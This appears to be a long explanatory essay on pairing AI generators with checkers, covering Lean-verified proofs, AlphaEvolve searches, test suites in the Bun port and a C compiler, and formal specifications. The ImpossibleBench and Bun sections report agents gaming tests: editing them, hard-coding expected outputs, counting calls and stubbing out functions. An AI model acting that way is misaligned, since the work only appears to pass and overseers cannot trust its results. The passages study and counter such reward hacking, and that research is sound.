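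Models gained the least from checking their own work, somewhat more from a checker in the same family, and the most from a checker in another family. The more a checker's solutions resembled another model's, the more likely it was to accept that model's mistakes. Developers choosing a checker should therefore consider how differently it solves problems, not just how well it scores.

Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, but were better at checking answers from other families. Training in reasoning had similar effects on the Qwen models.

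Part of the reason may be that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves less for an extra round of checking to find. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases show only that a model wrote as if it were checking, and the tests did not include the largest commercial models.

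Every question in these experiments was complete and had a known set of right answers. When a prompt is ambiguous, a checker from another model family can make the same mistake as the first model because it is given the same prompt. With task 294, a second model would probably also take "maximum value" to mean the largest number and approve a program that the user can't use.

Checking also helped more on some tasks than others, with the largest gains in logic puzzles and mathematics. Checking a completed Sudoku for repeated digits in each row, column and box is much easier than solving it. A factual answer is no easier to check than to produce, because a model that can't produce the correct year for a treaty can't verify another model's date either.

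## Proofs and program search with an exact checker

A short program can check a completed Sudoku and will never accept a wrong one, which makes it an exact checker. A model that usually fails at Sudoku can still give users reliable answers, because the checker rejects the wrong ones.

The model proposes an output, and the checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model tries again, using any feedback the checker gives. The model's error rate affects how long this takes, but not whether an accepted answer is right.

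### Many attempts with a small chance

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each of 500 independent outputs has a 1 percent chance of being right (p = 0.01, k = 500), the chance that at least one is right is about 99.3 percent. On average, five of the 500 are right, and an exact checker picks them out. A checker that accepted 1 percent of wrong outputs would also let through about five wrong ones.

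More attempts don't help on a problem if the chance of success per attempt is zero, and an average success rate can hide this. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance per attempt on half the problems and no chance on the rest, for an average of 1 percent. With 500 attempts at each problem, it will solve nearly all of the first half, or about half of all the problems.

The formula also fails when attempts share a mistake. If each program that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the ambiguous MBPP tasks had an independent 44 percent chance of being right, 25 programs would almost certainly include a correct one. In Richter and Papadakis's experiment, 25 programs included a correct one for only about half the tasks.

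### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, a few axioms and results already proved. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, stresses in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that the statement and the proof are separate pieces of code. Lean accepts a well-formed statement even if it is false, but rejects any attempted proof of it.

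When the checker rejects a proof, its output shows what went wrong. Suppose an agent tries to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n by treating even and odd n separately, but proves only the even case. Lean marks the gap and prints the remaining goal, that n² + n is even, along with the assumption that n is odd. The agent can then keep the even case and work on the odd one, whereas a prompt like "improve it" would not show which case was missing.

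Some error messages concern the code rather than the mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a file that failed with the error "Ambiguous term" on several lines. The agent worked out that Lean's library had two things called Gamma, and decided to use the full name of the one it meant.

A rejection from Lean shows only that one attempt failed. It doesn't show that the statement is false or the approach hopeless, so an agent trying to prove a false statement could go on fixing errors forever.

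Lean can also have bugs. Buzzard mentions a recent soundness bug, a fault that could let Lean accept an invalid proof. Checking the same proof with a second, independently written kernel reduces this risk. Even so, Lean catches mistakes that people miss. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of those three had any.

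### Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles published the first proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. In August 2026, Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write a version that Lean could check, which took them 11 days.

The agents followed a published account of Wiles's argument, so they didn't have to discover a new proof, but they did have to spell out every step, including those a human author would skip. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalization can now do.

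People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other Lean code. They occasionally set priorities, for instance by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. But the agents built on decades of human work, using Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, and adapting 106 files from two public projects, one of them led by Buzzard.

The project needed more than an exact checker. In several early attempts, the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped collaborating effectively. Anthropic solved this by moving them to Prove2Me, a platform that the Columbia University research lab DAPLab (2026) describes as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent can split a statement into smaller ones and prove the original assuming the smaller ones hold. Other agents look up the unproved statements and work on them in parallel.

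Splitting a proof also greatly reduces the number of steps an agent has to write. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the agent gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tries, so the agent has to write 10,240 steps on average. If Lean checks each step separately, the agent needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 in all.

This works only if the smaller statements are true, so other agents usually reviewed a statement before any agent tried to prove it. On the ninth day they found a false statement and corrected it, and that branch of the proof was complete less than three hours later. On the eleventh day, an agent approved a false lemma because it had argued a case instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample. Missing an error like this could waste a lot of time, but it could not put a false theorem into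 the finished proof, because no agent could prove the false statement.

Prove2Me checks each proof separately and treats the statements each proof relies on as true, so two statements could in principle depend on each other. After the platform marked the theorem as proved, the team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems, checked for circular dependencies and built everything as a single Lean project. This build would have failed if any step were missing or if the theorem needed more than Lean's three standard axioms. An independent kernel also accepted the proof.

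Lean's checks did not make the proof readable. By Claude's own assessment, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and the proof would fail most of Mathlib's mechanical entry rules. The loop improves only what the checker tests, so a requirement such as readability can go unmet even when every line passes.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. One agent led 999 others, and they all used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. They finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the first run and producing a proof one-seventh as long.

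The second run also started with more mathematics. The agents received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions these used, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. A list of true milestones removes much of the risk of trying to prove false ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the newer model, the larger team or the better starting point.

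### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification theorem lists all the simple ones. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete version in Lean, which dozens of agents produced in 24 days under the direction of the company's engineers and mathematicians.

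People planned more of this project in advance. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues publish the initial blueprint they gave the agents, a map of statements from 139 papers and books. They list 31 contributors.

| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, second run | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
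| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| Supplied by people | Goal, platform, occasional priorities | 60 statements, definitions, 47 proved lemmas, short sketch | Blueprint, direction by staff |

The published proof contained mistakes, most of them small, such as typos, errors in tables and dropped hypotheses (conditions that a result needs but its printed version omits). An expert may supply a missing condition without noticing, but Lean will reject the proof until someone states it. Beyond these, Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the team found a problem in a published argument and used a different one.

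Errors in the blueprint were tolerable because Lean checked the resulting proof. But Lean could not check whether the theorem, as written in Lean, matches what mathematicians mean by the classification.

### AlphaEvolve and graded scores

Lean either accepts or rejects a proof. In many other problems, the goal is to find the largest, smallest or fastest example of something, so a checker can also give a score that shows partial progress.

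AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses such scores to search for programs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, a function that scores programs. AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluator, because rewriting it might otherwise be the easiest way to get a higher score.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a loop in which AlphaEvolve picks programs from a database and prompts a language model to modify them. AlphaEvolve compiles and scores the new versions, then adds the best correct ones to the database. The loop resembles GEPA's search for prompts, but it produces a program.

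The program is often a method of searching for the answer rather than the answer itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) points out that this saves money, because the expensive model designs a search that ordinary computers can run cheaply. The paper applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, and AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most and improved on several.

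AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Anyone can confirm AlphaEvolve's method by expanding the formulas. Google DeepMind also reported a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centers, which recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity.

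A good evaluator often combines a score with a strict check. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) looks for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without a forbidden pattern. In a small version of the problem, the grid is 3 × 3 and no two rows may both have ones in the same two columns. These two grids obey the rule:

| | Grid A | Grid B |
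|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| Score | 5 | 6 |

A grid full of ones has a count of nine but breaks the rule, so the evaluator rejects it. Grid B has the highest possible score. If the evaluator reported only whether a grid had reached six, grid A would look no better than an empty one.

A search guided by a score can also get stuck. Adding a one anywhere in grid A breaks the rule, so a program that only adds ones will stop there. To reach grid B, it has to remove a one first, which temporarily lowers its score. AlphaEvolve reduces this problem by keeping a varied population of programs, for example in groups that develop independently, so the search doesn't depend on the single highest-scoring program.

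*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* warns that a search can get caught in a loop where the score creeps up by chance without real progress. This could happen if the score depends on a program's running time, which varies from run to run. If a thousand equally fast programs each run once, the one with the best time was lucky, and timing the leaders again would reveal this.

### Searching for elliptic curves

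Searches for elliptic curves of record rank show that a precise score can still be a poor guide. An elliptic curve is given by an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent points needed to generate its solutions in fractions, apart from a finite number of exceptions. A computer can confirm that a curve has rank at least 30 by checking that 30 given points satisfy the equation and are independent.

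The record rank was 28 from 2006 until 2024, when it rose to 29. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell used an internal Claude model to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that their prompt was relatively simple, although both know the field well. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November searchers had gone through roughly 10¹⁹ curves and found three of rank at least 32.

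Two nearly identical equations can have very different ranks, so slightly changing a and b in a curve of rank 31 is unlikely to produce one of rank 32. The new record curves all came from a technique that Noam Elkies developed in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing a particular kind of surface. Elkies's surface was the only useful one known until August 2026, but Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, has since found several others.

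With three successes in 10¹⁹ candidates, the search would be impossible if a language model had to write out each curve. It is feasible because ordinary programs can easily sift through trillions of curves. But no search of this kind can establish whether ranks have an upper limit, and the mathematicians Quanta Magazine interviewed see no sign of an idea, from any person or model, for settling that question.

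### Engineering designs and simulation

Engineering simulators usually give more helpful feedback. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 design tasks in nine fields. Each evaluation returns a pass or fail, a score from 0 to 100 and a log. For a temperature controller, a simulation might show that the temperature overshoots its target by 12 percent when the limit is 5 percent. The model then gets feedback showing which requirement its design missed and by how much.

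The task descriptions are long, averaging 779 tokens, and reviewers checked that they were complete. Many controllers may meet the requirements, and any of them is acceptable.

The best model, o3, passed 34.4 percent of its trials without feedback. Guo and colleagues then chose 71 tasks and gave four models their previous designs and the simulation results. Average pass rates rose with more rounds of revision, and o3 reached almost 60 percent after ten.

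Some of this increase may come from more attempts. In the trials without feedback, o3 made three independent attempts at each task. The reported consistency between these attempts implies that it solved 40 to 46 percent of tasks at least once. It would probably have solved more with ten independent attempts, though the tasks in the two experiments differed slightly.

Feedback did not help with analog circuits, such as amplifiers. All 12 models in the main test failed all five analog tasks in every trial, and the models that received feedback still failed after ten rounds. Guo and colleagues found that missing knowledge and violated constraints were the most common causes of failure across the benchmark. A log can show that a circuit violates a constraint, for example that an amplifier's gain is too low, but not how to redesign the circuit. Five tasks are too few for a general conclusion about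 analog design, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### When the loop improves results

These cases suggest that the loop works best when the target is fixed, checking is cheaper than searching, the feedback is informative and the generator sometimes comes close. A simple formula connects these conditions. If an attempt costs g to produce and c to check, and succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average and therefore costs

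(g + c) / p

The generator has to come close sometimes, because the compute required grows without limit as p approaches zero. A very small p may explain what happened with the analog circuits. Dividing the work can help, as it did with Fermat's Last Theorem, where an agent had almost no chance of writing the whole proof at once but a good chance of proving many of the pieces.

Informative feedback raises p from one attempt to the next. It matters less when attempts and checks take almost no compute, which is why the elliptic-curve searches could succeed with very little feedback.

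*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) notes that new algorithms often take little computation to evaluate but are hard to find. Large proofs take more computation to check. A full build of the first Fermat proof takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a larger machine. Six hours is much less than the 11 days that dozens of agents spent writing the proof, but a six-hour build after each of the 29,511 theorems would have taken about 20 years. Prove2Me avoided this by checking each piece separately.

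The formula also assumes that an accepted output stays acceptable. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* compares work with AlphaEvolve to ordinary science, where many details of an experiment become clear only after the first results. After seeing early results, a user may rewrite the evaluator, and the program that scored highest under the old one may then be useless. In the Fermat project, the agents corrected some of their intermediate statements, but the one-line goal stayed the same.

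## Software judged by test suites

A test suite runs a program on a limited list of inputs, unlike a proof in Lean, which covers every case of its theorem. A wrong program can therefore pass if it fails only on inputs outside that list. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example from HumanEval in which the task is to return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers, and it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

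### Why more attempts don't help

Suppose each output is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts every correct output and a share f of the incorrect ones. Out of N outputs, it accepts pN correct ones and (1 − p)fN incorrect ones. N cancels, so the share of accepted outputs that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

An exact checker accepts no incorrect outputs (f = 0), so every accepted output is correct, however small p is. When correct outputs are rare, even a small checker error greatly lowers the share of accepted outputs that are correct. If 1% of outputs are correct and the checker accepts 1% of the incorrect ones (p = f = 0.01), about half of the accepted outputs are wrong. Taking twice as many samples doubles both the correct and the incorrect outputs accepted, so the share stays the same.

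A developer could make 99 percent of the accepted outputs correct by reducing f to about 0.0001, or by keeping f at 0.01 and switching to a model that is right half the time.

Stroebl and colleagues tested whether repeated sampling would let weak models match strong ones, as many researchers hoped in 2024. They accepted programs that passed the original HumanEval and MBPP tests, then ran them on much larger test suites to see which were correct. The weaker a model was, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

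When tasks differ in difficulty, more attempts can also lower the share of accepted programs that are correct. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues estimate that 58 percent of tasks were easy, with an 87 percent chance of success per attempt, and the rest were hard, with a 13 percent chance. The tests accepted about a quarter of the wrong programs. The table shows what these values imply for 100 tasks if the model keeps trying until a program passes or it runs out of attempts.

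| Attempts allowed | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Nothing accepted | Accepted programs that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 11 | 33 | 84 |
| 2 | 64 | 17 | 18 | 79 |
| 5 | 70 | 25 | 5 | 73 |
| Unlimited | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72 |

The model solves most of the easy tasks on the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong than correct. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. In the actual experiments, when the harm was set at four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models.

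Some of the wrong programs may be reasonable readings of a vague description. One MBPP task asks for all the words of at least four characters in a text but doesn't mention punctuation. GPT-3.5's program failed the larger test suite because it counted "long." with its full stop as a word.

### The Bun port

Tests are easier to write when a working program already defines the correct behavior. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. He wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler prevents many of the memory errors that had caused Bun to crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes how up to 64 Claude agents at a time translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

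Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so the same suite could run on both versions. On one Linux system it contained 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. Beyond simple inputs and outputs, some tests checked for memory leaks, and others started thousands of processes or used up all the machine's network connections. Sumner merged the new code only when the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that the agents did not delete or skip any tests, and says he checked that the tests were actually running.

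Two more agents reviewed each change. They saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

By July 8, about eight weeks after the merge, Sumner's team knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the old version and no longer did. They had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently:

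- **A vanishing instruction:** In Zig, a line that checked a condition also added a file to a list. The equivalent Rust check disappears from release builds, and the instruction to add the file disappeared with it. Automatic page updates then failed in some projects, although they still worked in the builds developers use for debugging.
- **An odd number of bytes:** One text encoding, UTF-16, stores characters in units of two bytes. The old version ignored a leftover byte at the end of a file, but the new one crashed.
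- **A temporary number:** An agent had left a placeholder in the code that stores long filenames. This reduced the limit from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

Only a test that used more than 270,272 long filenames would have caught the last error. Nineteen regressions is a small number for a program of this size, but it includes only those found before the first stable release.

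The team also used methods that don't depend on the test suite. They completed 11 rounds of AI security review and began continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program generated inputs to look for failures. The fuzzer ran Bun's parsers for code and data files 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes.

Prisma ran the new version in its hosting service and found that it behaved better than the previous stable release under the conditions the company cared about. But Prisma cautioned that the translated code still needed review, as did the parts where Rust's memory protections don't apply.

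### Rebuilding games

Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games can use an even stricter check. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that in matching decompilation, the new source code has to compile to exactly the same bytes as the original game. If it does, the two programs behave the same way on every input, including those nobody thought to test.

The check also rejects some correct code, because different instructions can do the same thing. The agents therefore need more attempts, but no incorrect code passes. Bun's developers couldn't use this check, because translating a program into another language changes its bytes.

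In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) describes a team that began a similar project without such a check. In the first month, three agents rebuilt about 80 percent of a first-person shooter while a fourth reviewed their work. The game started, displayed its menu and loaded maps, so the team assumed the code was good. But the agents had invented some of the logic, left out parts that seemed unnecessary and used the wrong data types. The code was very readable, which made the errors less obvious.

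Heumann's explanation is that the team had never defined "correctness". They wanted to modernize the game as well as reproduce it, so the reviewing agent couldn't tell whether a difference was an error or an improvement. It also tended to accept the other agents' comments justifying their changes. Sumner had a similar problem with long comments defending workarounds, and told the reviewers to reject them.

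The team then put off modernizing *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and built an automatic check that compared each function with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that 83 percent of the functions now match byte for byte. The others aren't necessarily wrong, but the comparison provides no evidence that they are right.

Even a perfect match covers only part of what people want from a decompiled game. Many want a version for another type of computer, which the comparison doesn't test. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that decomp.dev, a site that tracked how much of each game volunteers had matched, closed in October. Its administrator complained that people had used AI to release barely functional versions of unfinished projects, and that the percentages had become "a hollow numbers game".

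### A C compiler built by 16 agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026. Over two weeks, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the language C from scratch, at a cost of just under $20,000. A compiler translates source code into a program a computer can run. The agents' compiler has 100,000 lines and can compile Linux, the database PostgreSQL and the game *Doom*.

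Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He concludes that the checker has to be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". He collected existing compiler tests, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added a system that tested every change against the existing code.

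Long test printouts filled the agents' limited context, so the tests printed only a few lines and saved the details in a file. Agents could also spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a quick option that ran a random 1 or 10 percent of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, which made it easy to notice when something broke, but the samples differed between agents. Sixteen independent 10 percent samples would together cover about 81 percent of the tests (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

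Linux was harder because compiling it was a single large task. All 16 agents fixed the same bug and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. His test program compiled a random selection of files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting system worked, the selected files were not the problem. If it failed, the agent could switch some of those files to GCC and try again.

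If one file among 1,000 causes the failure, halving the set of possible files with each build finds it in about ten builds. Some failures occurred only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and these required an additional search.

The finished compiler passed 99 percent of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used, but it is not a replacement for GCC. The programs it compiles run more slowly than GCC's, even when GCC's optimizations are turned off. The code for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs must fit in 32 kilobytes. The compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations, but the fixes often broke something else.

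Chris Lattner, an expert on compilers, reviewed the compiler and sees rewriting and translating existing software as work that AI can increasingly do (summarized in Willison, 2026). Bun, the game and the compiler all fit this description. In each case, people had already decided what the program should do, and an older program or its tests recorded many of those decisions.

### Working programs with security holes

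Carlini used to test companies' software for security weaknesses, and he worries about programmers releasing code they have never checked themselves. Ordinary tests check that a feature works for its intended users, but a secure program also has to resist people who use it in ways its developers didn't intend.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this difference in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* with a benchmark called SusVibes. They looked for open-source projects in which a programmer had written a feature with a security hole that someone later fixed. They removed the feature's code and asked an agent to write it again from a description of only what the feature should do. One set of tests then checked whether the new code worked, and another checked for the security hole.

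The version of the study published in 2026 has 186 tasks. The best combination for working code, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, passed the functional tests on 57.0 percent of tasks but passed both sets on only 11.8 percent. About four in five of its working programs were therefore insecure. If a user relied on the functional tests to find code that both works and is secure, the false acceptance rate would be

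f = (57.0 − 11.8) / (100 − 11.8) ≈ 0.51

One task was to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a system for building websites. When an account has no usable password, the secure version still does a dummy calculation so every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately. Its result was correct, but an attacker could measure the response times to find out which usernames exist.

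The agents' prompts already included a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues also tried having the agent choose the likely weaknesses from a list before writing code, and telling it exactly which type of weakness to avoid.

| Instruction | Working (%) | Working and secure (%) | Working programs that are secure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0 | 11.8 | 21 |
| Agent chooses likely weaknesses | 50.0 | 14.5 | 29 |
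| Prompt names the weakness | 55.4 | 15.1 | 27 |

Naming the weakness raised the number of tasks solved securely from about 22 to 28 out of 186. The agents still had to work out where the weakness could occur and how to prevent it. When they chose the weaknesses themselves, they selected about seven types per task and often missed the right one. Most tasks involved only one type. Some programs that had been correct and secure also stopped working, perhaps because the agent focused on security and neglected the feature.

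These rates don't measure how often agents write insecure code in general, because every task is one where a human programmer had already made a security mistake. With SWE-agent, the newest model tested, Gemini 3 Pro (released in November 2025), wrote twice as many working programs as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only about 35 percent of each model's working programs were secure.

### Tests that contradict the task

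In the formula for accepted outputs, f is a fixed property of the checker. But an agent that can read the tests can write code designed to pass them, and if it can also edit the tests, it can make almost any program pass.

To measure how often agents put tests ahead of their instructions, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made the tests contradict the written task in *ImpossibleBench*. In some tasks they changed one expected result, for example from 2 to 3. In others they added a test that conflicts with an existing one, so a function would have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. The instructions said to follow the written task and not to change the tests. No solution that follows these instructions can pass, so every pass shows that the agent put the tests first.

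In a set of tasks based on real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of those with one changed result and 54 percent of those with conflicting tests. It may have taken some of the changed results for requirements that the description had left out. That explanation is less plausible when two tests contradict each other. On short programming problems with one changed result, GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent.

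The simplest way to cheat was to edit the tests, which accounted for more than 79 percent of the Claude models' cheating cases. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Some programs checked for the test input and returned the expected value. Others counted how often the test had called them and changed their output based on the count, or returned an object that evaluated as equal to anything.

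Wording made a large difference on the short problems with conflicting tests. GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of tasks when instructed to follow the description and pass all the tests, but on only 1 percent when instructed to stop and explain any test that contradicted the description. The first instruction was impossible to follow, so part of the 92 percent reflects a bad prompt. On the larger projects, the strict wording helped much less, with a cheating rate of 54 percent compared with 66 percent for a looser prompt.

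Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a person worked better there. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent, although Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Letting agents resubmit after a failed test raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33 to 38 percent across all models. It also raised success on the original tasks from 80 to 83 percent.

All the models in ImpossibleBench are from 2025, but agents still took similar shortcuts in 2026. During the Bun port, Sumner asked Claude to make every part of the program compile. When functions had errors, Claude replaced them with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. A change to the instructions stopped this within a few hours, and the test suite would probably have caught many of the empty functions later.

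### Making tests harder to pass by mistake

Hiding some of the tests from the agent can strengthen a test suite. This reduced cheating to almost zero in ImpossibleBench, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, probably because the visible tests contained details missing from the descriptions. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them preserved that information and worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. However, read-only access can't stop a program from recognizing a test input.

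Developers can also use property-based testing, in which they write properties that should hold for any input and software checks them on many random inputs. *The Specification Spectrum* illustrates this with a sorting function, whose output should never have a larger number before a smaller one. That property alone isn't enough, because a function that always returns an empty list would pass. A second property, that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input, rules this out.

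Random testing can still miss rare errors. The UTF-16 bug in Bun appeared when a file began with a certain two-byte mark followed by an odd number of bytes. A file of random bytes has a 1 in 65,536 chance of beginning with that mark, and half of the files that do would have an odd length, so about 1 file in 131,000 would reveal the bug. Ten thousand random files would miss it 93 percent of the time. If the tester put the mark at the start of half the files, one file in four would trigger the bug, and 20 files would almost certainly reveal it. Bun's fuzzers reduce the need to know about such marks in advance by keeping the inputs that reach new parts of the code and varying them further.

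A reference program makes random testing more powerful because it supplies the expected output for every input. Running both versions of Bun on the same odd-length file would show that one returns text and the other crashes. But a reference can have faults too. The last Zig version of Bun leaked about 3 megabytes of memory each time it built a particular project, and comparing the finished builds would not reveal the leak.

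Tests can also treat a limit of the reference implementation as correct behavior. One of Bun's tests expected an error when a file contained 25,000 nested tables, because the old version ran out of memory on them. The Rust version needed less memory and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

New software usually has no earlier program to compare with, so someone has to decide what the tests should require. In task 294, a property-based test could check that no number in the list is larger than the result. That test would reject the program the exercise's author wanted, which returns 4 for a list containing 5.5. Running the test on a million random lists would not correct the misunderstanding.

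## Formal specifications written by models

A property-based test checks whether a program follows a rule on many inputs. If someone states the rule in a mathematical language, a proof tool can prove that the program follows it for every input. Few programmers can write such formal specifications, so researchers have begun asking models to do it. But the model works from the user's request, which may lack information that both the specification and the program need.

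### Removing duplicates from a list

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. A model might start with two plausible rules: the output contains no repeats, and every number in the output comes from the input. An empty list satisfies both rules, so a program that always returns an empty list would come with a valid proof that it meets its specification.

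The table shows how further rules narrow the possibilities. Each row keeps the rules above it.

| Rule | Outputs still allowed |
|---|---|
| No repeats, and every number comes from the input | 65, including the empty list |
| Every number that occurs once in the input appears in the output | 30 |
| Numbers stay in the order in which they first occur | 2: "1, 2, 3, 4" and "1, 3, 4" |

Lists with several repeated numbers need one more rule. For 1, 1, 2, 2, the rules so far allow four outputs, two of which keep one repeated number and drop the other. If the program has to treat all repeated numbers alike, only "1, 2" and the empty list remain. The empty list is a reasonable answer, so a rule that banned it would have been wrong.

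The two remaining readings are to keep one copy of each repeated number or to drop repeated numbers entirely. Someone cleaning up a mailing list wants the first, and someone looking for customers who ordered only once wants the second. One more rule would specify either reading, but only the user can say which one they meant.

The rule about order also determined which copy of each number to keep, which the request had not specified. A user who wanted to keep the last copy would expect 1, 3, 2, 4.

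A formal specification can easily have a gap even when the intended behavior is clear. Lahiri's rules for dropping repeated numbers require that every number in the output occur exactly once in the input, and that every number occurring exactly once in the input appear in the output. They exclude the output 1, 2, 3, 4, as intended, but allow 1, 1, 3, 4, because neither rule forbids the program from repeating a number in its output.

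### Accepting wrong programs and rejecting right ones

A specification can fail in two ways: it can accept wrong programs or reject right ones. Lahiri calls a specification complete if it rejects wrong behavior and sound if it accepts right behavior. Tests can measure both before anyone has written a program. Each test pairs an input with a correct output, and software then alters the output to make it wrong:

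false rejection rate = correct outputs rejected / correct outputs tried

false acceptance rate = altered outputs accepted / altered outputs tried

Suppose the user wants to remove every number that appears more than once, so the correct output is 1, 3, 4. Four altered outputs might be the empty list; 1, 3; 1, 3, 3, 4; and 1, 2, 3, 4. The first row of rules accepts the correct output and three of the altered ones, a false acceptance rate of 75 percent. All three rows together accept only one of the altered outputs, 1, 2, 3, 4, which reduces the rate to 25 percent. A specification for keeping one copy of each number would reject the correct output.

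Deliberately altered programs produce more realistic mistakes. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) used them to check the specifications for 1,006 programming-contest problems. A model wrote five plausible but faulty versions of each program, and another tool made small changes to the code. The researchers kept a model-written version only if it passed some of the ordinary tests and failed others, because a version that passes them all may be correct and one that fails them all is too easy to catch.

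The wrong outputs showed that 60 specifications were too weak, even though people had already reviewed these specifications. In one problem, the task is to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or to return −1 twice if the number is absent. The specification for this problem accepted the positions −9 and −8.

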